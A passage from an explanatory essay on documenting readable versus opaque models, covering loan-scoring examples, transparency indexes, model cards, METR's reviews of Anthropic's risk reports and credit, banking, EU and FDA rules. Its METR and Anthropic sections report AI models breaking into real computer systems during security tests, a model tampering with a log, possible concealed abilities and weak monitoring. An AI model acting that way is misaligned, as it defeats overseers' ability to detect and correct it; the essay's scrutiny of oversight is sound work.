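| Rule list | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Neural network | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

With these results, the claim would be true, because the test record helps people using the network twice as much as people using the rule list. But people using the network with a test record would only do as well as people using the rule list without one. Documentation can matter more for an opaque model and still leave its users worse off than they would be with a readable model and the same documentation.

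If each loan officer judged one wrong recommendation, the experiment would need about 3,000 officers to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap between the two improvements. Detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, such as 50% and 60%, would take about a quarter as many. Giving each officer several wrong recommendations would reduce the number of officers needed. The researchers would also have to include correct recommendations, because otherwise an officer who overruled everything would get a perfect score. And they would have to include some errors that the test record doesn't mention, to see whether having the record makes people less alert to them.

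The results would apply to people who use a model case by case. An auditor instead decides whether the lender should use the model at all. Researchers could test whether the same models and documents help auditors by giving them enough time to study both and asking them to find a planted fault.

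## Whether published documentation is complete and accurate

A test record can help a loan officer only if the lender wrote one, included the unfavorable facts and reported them accurately. A reader can make up for some omissions about a short rule list by reading the rules, but most of what a developer leaves out about a neural network stays unknown. Gaps in documentation therefore matter most for models that people can't read. Researchers have measured these gaps fairly thoroughly, but they know much less about how often the published information is wrong.

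### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model trained on a broad range of data and then adapted to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind popular chatbots, which are far too complex to read. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop foundation models on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company should disclose, such as how much hardware it used for training or the top five sources of its licensed data.

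The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. This was the third edition, and it appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | Indicators | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
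| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Whatever was already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | A revised 100 | Reports by seven companies, the researchers' own searches for six |

The method changed each time, which complicates Wan and colleagues' description of this as progress followed by a reversal. In 2024 the indicators stayed the same, but companies could add information they had never published, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. That accounts for much of the 21-point rise. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators significantly and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time. The newcomers can't explain the whole fall, since leaving out xAI and Midjourney,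 the two lowest, would raise the average only to about 45.5. The averages don't show how much of the rest comes from stricter indicators.

Some of the decline happened because companies disclosed less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its flagship model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, drops that seem too large for stricter indicators alone to explain.

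The scores also depend on effort, because companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very bad score but have little to gain from a very good one.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the models' economic effects. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions may repeat memorized answers, so even 3,000 correct answers could be poor evidence of how it will perform on new cases.

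Outsiders can't recover most of this information by querying a model or examining its weights, so the documents are least complete where readers have no other source. The Index covers only foundation models, so it can't show whether developers of readable models document them any better. Arkansas's loss of the data behind its home-care formula suggests that they may not.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

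Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, usually with a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often neglect the optional sections on bias, risks and limitations. The evidence it cites includes a 2024 analysis of about 32,000 Hugging Face model cards by Liang and colleagues.

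*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards and marked 11 topics in each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs. About 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered bias, but often superficially. More than 80% did not mention interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's workings.

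That last gap may be the most excusable, although it looks bad for anyone who hopes that documents will make up for opacity. Developers of neural networks usually can't explain how their models reach an answer, so an honest section on the subject might be one sentence long. They can always report which safety tests they ran, but about a third of the cards omit this information.

The cards are also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in them, including 97 for information about usage. A buyer who can't find a section on limitations has to work out whether the developer left it out or called it something else.

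Measures of completeness can differ widely. Mamirov and colleagues later scored 50 models from public documents, using three language models that voted on each topic. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results, although Wan and colleagues had given it 14 out of 100. The two groups didn't examine exactly the same documents, but much of the difference probably comes from their checklists. Mamirov and colleagues assign 45 of their 100 points to safety tests and severe risks, such as help with making weapons. Wan and colleagues assign 29 points to training data and computing power, for which Mamirov and colleagues give at most 18. A company that reports many safety tests and nothing about its data would score much higher on Mamirov and colleagues' checklist.

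On the checklist, documentation for the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available for tests of deception. Some were image models, for which such tests may make little sense, so not every lost point is an omission.

### People who adapt open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, examine and retrain them. This gives users white-box access, which many auditors lack, but they still need the model card to learn where a model came from. Chae and colleagues argue that current model cards are inadequate for these users.

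Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. But developers often fill these fields with only a general warning, for example that the model may produce harmful content, and leave out how they tested the model, which failures they saw and what kinds of attack defeat its safeguards.

The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much model cards covered safety and similar subjects. Who developed the model mattered far more. Higher demand for a model therefore doesn't seem to lead its developers to document it better.

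Chae and colleagues are most concerned about what they call hidden heritage. Developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or use the older model to grade the new one's answers. The new model may then pick up the older one's behaviors, including what it refuses to do, but model cards rarely disclose the older model's role consistently. Suppose a lender adapts an open model to answer customers' questions about debt, and that model was trained using an older one known for giving bad advice about overdrafts. The lender could run its own tests, but if the card didn't mention the older model, it would have no particular reason to test the advice about overdrafts.

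Some cards omit rules that the developer has already written. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would cover which models a model was derived from, its safety training and its behaviour under realistic attacks. But a new template won't make developers fill it in, and many already neglect the existing sections on risk.

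### What a data summary leaves out

Developers could fill the largest gap in the Index by publishing a summary of the sources, size, dates and languages of their training data. Will Orr, who studies how people make datasets, argued in October 2026 that such summaries hide the decisions behind a dataset.

The lender in the earlier examples might truthfully write that it trained its network on 400,000 loans made between 2015 and 2023. But an engineer might have dropped everyone with an incomplete employment history because their records were awkward to process, which would remove many self-employed people and recent immigrants. The team might also have counted borrowers who paid three weeks late as having defaulted, which would make the network rate people with irregular pay as riskier. Neither decision would appear in a description of the final dataset's contents.

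Wan and colleagues' indicators cover some of this. Three concern how and why a company processed its data, and another concerns the instructions it gave to the people who produced data for it. A company could meet all four without mentioning the options it rejected. The process records that archivists want would include those options, but somebody has to write such records during the work, because people forget their reasons and change jobs.

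### Cards written by language models

Language models could write much of the documentation. Mamirov and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with showing that language models can generate both model cards and data cards. Toma and colleagues found at least one error, usually a minor one, in nearly half of the automatically generated cards they tested, and someone reading a single card wouldn't know whether it contained an error.

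Automatic cards could cover models that nobody would otherwise document, use the same section names throughout, and change with every new version. They would also be cheap. Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 scoring 50 models with language models, and drafting cards for those models would probably not cost vastly more.

When a language model writes documentation, it is hard to decide who vouches for its accuracy. If a developer writes that it hasn't tested a medical model on children, the developer should know whether this is true, and a hospital can hold the developer to it. A language model might write the same sentence because the files don't mention children. The developer might have tested the medical model on children without publishing the results, or might never have thought about children.

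If language models also grade the cards, as they did for Mamirov and colleagues, a fluent card could be rated "detailed" even though no person had checked it. Developers could reduce this problem by naming an employee who has read the card and is responsible for it, and by labeling which statements come from their own records and which the language model inferred.

### Checking a document against the model

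All these surveys measure completeness. A developer could fill in every section of a card and still get the facts wrong.

Readability helps people check a document's claims about a model's behaviour, but not its claims about the model's history. Suppose the lender's card states that a higher income never counts against an applicant. Anyone can check this against the three-line rule list, but checking it for the loan network requires access to the model. If the card also states that the lender tested 3,000 applications, an outsider would have to see the lender's files to check, because neither model contains any trace of those tests.

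Outsiders can at least run their own tests on an opaque model once a company releases it, but not on one that the company uses only internally. Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, cover both released and internal models. The evaluation group METR has compared several of these reports with evidence that the public can't see.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey summary wrongly counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to show much. Without other evidence, it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such work, and because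 the model had since been public for some time without anyone reporting that it could.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, covered models up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report included an internal model the company had no plans to release. It also raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

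Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern safeguards that would probably limit the harm if something went wrong.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to align the models. Anthropic keeps building more capable models, so limited ability will become a weaker reason to think the risk is low.

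They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Finding nothing is therefore only weak reassurance, as with the search for a hidden objective.

The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have discovered this from the text.

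Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. They compared a document with its fuller internal version and didn't test any models, so they could have missed anything that the internal version also left out.

### True, but easy to misread

In November, METR published a review of a different part of the August report, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review shows that a published statement can be accurate and still give the wrong impression.

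*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the internal version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

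METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the assumptions. With measurements this uncertain, better wording wouldn't have settled whether the rate had passed the threshold of two. But a document could have given the range, so that readers would know the threshold might already have been passed. They wouldn't learn that from "not yet".

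### Outside checks

These reviews are good evidence that outsiders with access can find errors and omissions that ordinary readers can't. They all concern one evaluator and one company, however, and the terms varied:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment | The internal report | Could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
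| November assessment of AI research | The internal report, data on unreleased models, interviews with staff | Could redact, and did |
| Team of six, from October | Internal tools and systems | No veto over the risk analysis |

The last row comes from *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on an arrangement that gives the METR team nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff.

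Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't always mean the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Anthropic let METR describe what was missing, which helps, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

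Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that trust in METR is misplaced because it has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. METR has still published several unflattering findings about Anthropic, but readers can't know whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have gone further.

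Even a fully independent reviewer needs checkable claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR's experience fits this, since it could establish that one survey answer was missing but could offer only a best guess about misalignment.

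### Logs and updates

A log that a system makes automatically doesn't depend on what its developers think worth writing down, and it can be used to correct what they have published. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These revealed a fourth incident, from January.

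Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The July post had given the wrong number of incidents, and Anthropic could correct it because the transcripts still existed. It might not have looked again if it hadn't been preparing the transcripts for an outsider.

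Logs have weaknesses too. Reading 481 million transcripts at one a minute, without a break, would take more than 900 years, so people have to rely on software, which in this case meant the same family of models they were investigating. A model may also be able to tamper with the log, as METR found after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A log is much more trustworthy if a separate program writes it where the model can't reach it.

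There is less evidence about updates. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers rarely revise their documentation when they change a model, and that many keep no proper record of versions. They recommend publishing machine-readable documentation, which would make changes easier to spot, but they haven't tested whether this makes it more accurate. The best argument for updates is how quickly a published judgement can go out of date, as Anthropic's judgement of "very low" did after six months. The August report also disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off.

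Replacing an old document with a new one can hide what changed. METR avoided this with the February report. When Anthropic planned changes in response to METR's criticisms, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A lender could do the same with its model card. A loan officer could then see when a warning about self-employed applicants was removed, and ask whether the lender had fixed the problem or only deleted the warning.

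## Whether the law should ask more of opaque models

No general law requires a lender to publish a model card or to keep an old warning on one. A legislature could require both, but it would then have to decide whether a lender with a neural network should provide more documentation than a lender with a three-line rule list. Existing laws rarely address this question explicitly. Most base duties on how people use a system, how they built it or how large the organisation is, and very few on whether anyone can read the model.

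### What Europe counts as AI

Most of the European Union's AI Act applies only to tools that meet its definition of an "AI system". Under Article 3(1), an AI system works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act excludes systems that run on rules defined only by people. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), the definition attracted a lot of lobbying and still left many questions open.

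The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude spreadsheets, database searches and other programs that follow fixed instructions, as well as forecasts that repeat last week's average temperature. They cover nearly every kind of machine learning, including GANs. They also cover expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, because these draw logical conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded.

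The loan network is therefore an AI system, and the three-line list probably isn't if the lender's staff wrote it. The same list probably would be an AI system if a program like CORELS had learned it from past loans, though applicants would see no difference. The definition depends more on where the rules came from than on whether people can read them.

The treatment of readable models such as logistic regression is less clear. The Commission's guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", and treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This may not exempt an ordinary credit score, though a lender might read it that way. The Commission's examples are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, not decisions about people, and the Act names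 credit scoring as a high-risk use. Exempting the method that lenders have relied on for decades would leave many credit scores outside that category. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

Robodebt's income averaging would almost certainly fall outside the definition. The Arkansas home-care formula might fall within it, depending on whether its 16 pages of rules count as an expert system or as plain instructions.

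### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act imposes few duties on a system just for being AI, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face none. The main documentation duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk systems by use, including hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring. The same rules therefore apply to a decision tree trained to score borrowers as to a neural network trained to do so.

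Annex IV sets out the technical file that the provider must write before putting a high-risk system on the market or into service, and must then keep up to date. The file covers the system's intended purpose and general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, the origin and labelling of the training data, human oversight, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This is close to the file Selbst and Barocas wanted the lender's engineer to have. An applicant who is refused a loan can't demand to see it, though regulators can.

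Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the deployer (the organisation that used the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision and for the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III uses, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even when an employee made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

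None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both groups include systems that many people would want documented soon. National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first and medical devices in the second.

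Article 86 depends on the Act's high-risk classification, although it is not itself one of the high-risk duties, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027. The amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The length of the documentation can therefore depend on the size of the company, but not on how opaque its model is.

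### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is already in force and has no exemption for simple systems. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

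An Austrian case tested how much information is enough. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court ruled that this didn't explain her score. The city of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but declined to, even though the firm had told her nothing more.

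The next court appointed an expert, who wanted the firm to disclose the mathematical formula, the customer's data, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the firm's account. If the formula was simple enough, these disclosures would have let her understand how the firm had calculated her score.

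The Court of Justice of the European Union defined the duty differently. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally block a customer's request for information.

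The ruling treats both lenders alike, but the lender with the rule list can comply much more easily. It can write that the applicant's debt payments took 40% of her income and that payments below 1,050 a month would have got her the loan. The lender with the network can rerun her application with lower payments and accurately report the result. But that lender would struggle to say how the network used her data in general, and listing the network's 20,301 weights would not explain it.

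### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must also give refused consumers the specific principal reasons, whatever model they use, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Lenders cannot give failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason, according to the text of the regulation quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if an applicant can't see how a factor such as the age of her car relates to repaying a loan. When a loan officer decides by judgement, the reasons must be ones the officer actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The woman with the debts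 could therefore learn that they were the problem without learning about the 1,050.

For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts two methods of choosing the reasons, along with any other that gives similar results. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, each factor earns points:

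| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Income | 18 | 25 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 12 |

The first method gives debt payments (12 points short) and length of residence (10 short) as the applicant's two main reasons. The second gives income (17 short) and debt payments (15 short). Both answers are acceptable, and she wouldn't know which method the lender had used. The lender therefore needs to document its choice of method, even though the score is fully readable.

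A neural network does not assign points to individual factors. Its owner has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, whose results depend partly on the comparison group, and then has to be confident that the estimates describe what the network did.

A 2022 CFPB circular on complex algorithms warned, in the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

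The withdrawal changed less than it might seem to, because the duty to give accurate reasons remains in the regulation, which has no exception for complex models. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 documents without disputing their contents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". It did remove an explicit warning to lenders and a document that applicants could conveniently cite.

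### Guidance for banks

Bank regulators come closest to asking more of complex models. From 2011, American banks followed guidance called SR 11-7, which called for records detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

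Under the new guidance, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and testing should be more rigorous for models that are complex or important to the bank. Reviewers who can't evaluate a model's theory can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. But the documentation section is now only two sentences long. It says that adequate records help, mainly with continuity and fixing problems, but doesn't describe what they should contain.

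The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers the loan network but not a language model that advises loan officers, and it may not cover the rule list. Banks must still choose suitable controls for excluded systems themselves. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

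The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies of any size. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Institutions are to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and match their documentation and checks to the rating. A model's complexity, autonomy and effect on customers can all raise its rating, so a simple model that decides who gets a mortgage could still need extensive documentation.

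### Software that a doctor can check

American medical law offers a clear example of a duty that depends on whether people can examine the basis for a system's advice. Since 2016, software that advises health professionals has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It can't analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, it must support a professional's decision instead of dictating it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently.

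The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current interpretation, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing a version three weeks old. It recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth condition state the software's purpose, users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that they describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents her own patients, report the results of clinical studies, and have the software point out missing information about the patient. The FDA recommends that developers provide this information however simple or complex their software is, even if they keep its workings proprietary.

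The FDA does not read the fourth condition as excluding every opaque model. A developer can summarise its approach as "AI/ML techniques" at a level of detail that suits the user. The previous guidance, from 2022, called for plain-language information on the algorithm's logic or methods, according to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*. In the 2026 version, the summary "could include" this information. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* called the 2022 expectations "virtually impossible to meet".

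The FDA is in effect allowing a good document to substitute for a readable model. A doctor could learn from such a document that the developers tested the software on few patients over 80, but it would be harder for her to tell whether the software's advice about a particular 85-year-old was wrong.

Readability doesn't guarantee an exemption. The FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions, because doctors wouldn't have time to review its reasoning and people under pressure rely too heavily on automated advice. So a sepsis alarm would probably not qualify, even if its formula were a short published sum. The AI in the Swedish mammography trial would fail the first condition for exemption because it analyses images.

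### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Who gets the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV | An AI system with a high-risk use | Regulators | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision using most Annex III systems | The person affected, on request | Doubtful before December 2027 |
| GDPR | A significant, solely automated decision | The person affected | In force |
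| Regulation B | Refusing credit | The applicant | In force; circulars on algorithms withdrawn |
| SR 26-2 | A complex quantitative model, mainly at a large bank | The bank and its supervisors | Current, but not enforceable by itself |
| Guideline E-23 | Any model at a federally regulated institution | The institution and its supervisor | From May 2027 |
| FDA exemption | Advice that a clinician can independently review | The clinician | Statute in force; guidance not binding |

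California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, place their main duties on high-revenue developers of models that took enormous computing power to train.

### The case for stricter duties

People who want stricter duties for more opaque models can argue that testing has limits, so a regulator who can't read a model needs a detailed record of how the lender tested it. A law could require that much detail only for models that regulators can't assess by reading them, which would spare a small credit union whose model has three rules a lot of paperwork. It would also give lenders a reason to choose a readable model when it is equally accurate, as Rudin recommends.

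Katherine Strandburg gives a further reason in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019). Most of the debate concerns explanations to the people a decision affects, but she points out that those who design a decision system also have to explain things to one another. Some people set the goals, others turn them into criteria, and others apply the criteria to individual cases. She compares turning goals into criteria to rulemaking by American agencies, which normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider objections and state the basis for their final choice. This process forces agencies to think and lets outsiders catch mistakes.

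Suppose a benefits agency proposes to replace its rules with a neural network. It can publish the network's purpose, the outcome it predicts, its training data, its test results and how staff will use it. Strandburg concludes that such information can do much of what reasons have traditionally done in rulemaking. But it can't fully replace them. A nurse who reads a proposed rule can object that it ignores people whose condition changes from week to week. She can't find that gap in a table of weights, and the agency's data scientists may not know enough about nursing to look for it. An opaque tool therefore makes it harder to foresee how its criteria will handle unusual cases or new situations.

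Strandburg's argument supports extra duties before an agency adopts an opaque model. These duties might include trials on unusual cases that nurses have chosen. The argument doesn't support relaxing the other duties for simple rules, because the traditional reasons for publishing and defending a rule apply fully to simple ones.

### The case for the same duties everywhere

Opponents of special rules for opaque models point first to the systems those rules would not cover. A law aimed at neural networks would not have covered Robodebt or the Arkansas formula, and a law that used the EU's definition of AI would probably not have covered Robodebt either.

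The GDPR partly fills this gap in Europe because it also covers simple automated decisions, but it mainly entitles people to information about their own cases. A recipient in a case like Arkansas's could learn which answers had reduced her hours and still not discover that the software had miscoded cerebral palsy. Finding that error takes test reports of the kind listed in Annex IV, which the AI Act may not require for a hand-written formula.

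A trigger based on opacity would also be hard to apply. Regulators would have to decide whether a decision tree with 512 leaves, a model with 100 curves, or a neural network with a readable last step counts as readable. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue that their own models are readable. A lender could train a network, have its staff copy the network's main patterns into 40 pages of rules, and present the result as a hand-written system. Regulators could much more easily determine whether a system helps to decide who gets a loan.

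Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen dispute a different part of the case for special duties. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2024), they argue that lawmakers who demand explanations of opaque models won't get what they want. People need explanations to plan what to do next, learn the actual reasons for a decision and judge whether somebody deserves blame. Most current methods only produce explanations after the fact, and these may not contain the real reasons. Babic and Cohen would rather have lawmakers choose openly between requiring a readable model, which may sometimes be less accurate, and allowing an opaque one without pretending that anyone has explained it.

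This is a serious problem for laws that require the actual reasons, as Regulation B and the Court of Justice's ruling do. It is less of a problem when a lender changes one input, reruns the model and reports the new result. That result shows how the model actually behaves rather than approximating it, and it can help the applicant plan, but it can still mislead her. If lower debts, a higher income or a longer time at her address would each have reversed the refusal, the lender can choose which one to tell her about, and none of them shows that the refusal was right.

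### One duty, different evidence

The two positions are closer than they appear. A law could require every lender to support the same claims but let the evidence depend on the model. To support the claim that a higher income never counts against an applicant, the lender with the rule list could submit its three lines and a short argument, while the lender with the network would have to submit a full test record. The opaque model would then need more documentation, and the law would not have to define opacity.

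Regulators would need enough expertise to judge when reading a model is sufficient, and reading the wrong thing could mislead them. Arkansas had 16 pages of rules, but its software didn't apply them correctly. So a lender that relies on its rules being readable would also have to show that the program making the decisions applies them, which takes a copy of the code and at least a few test cases.
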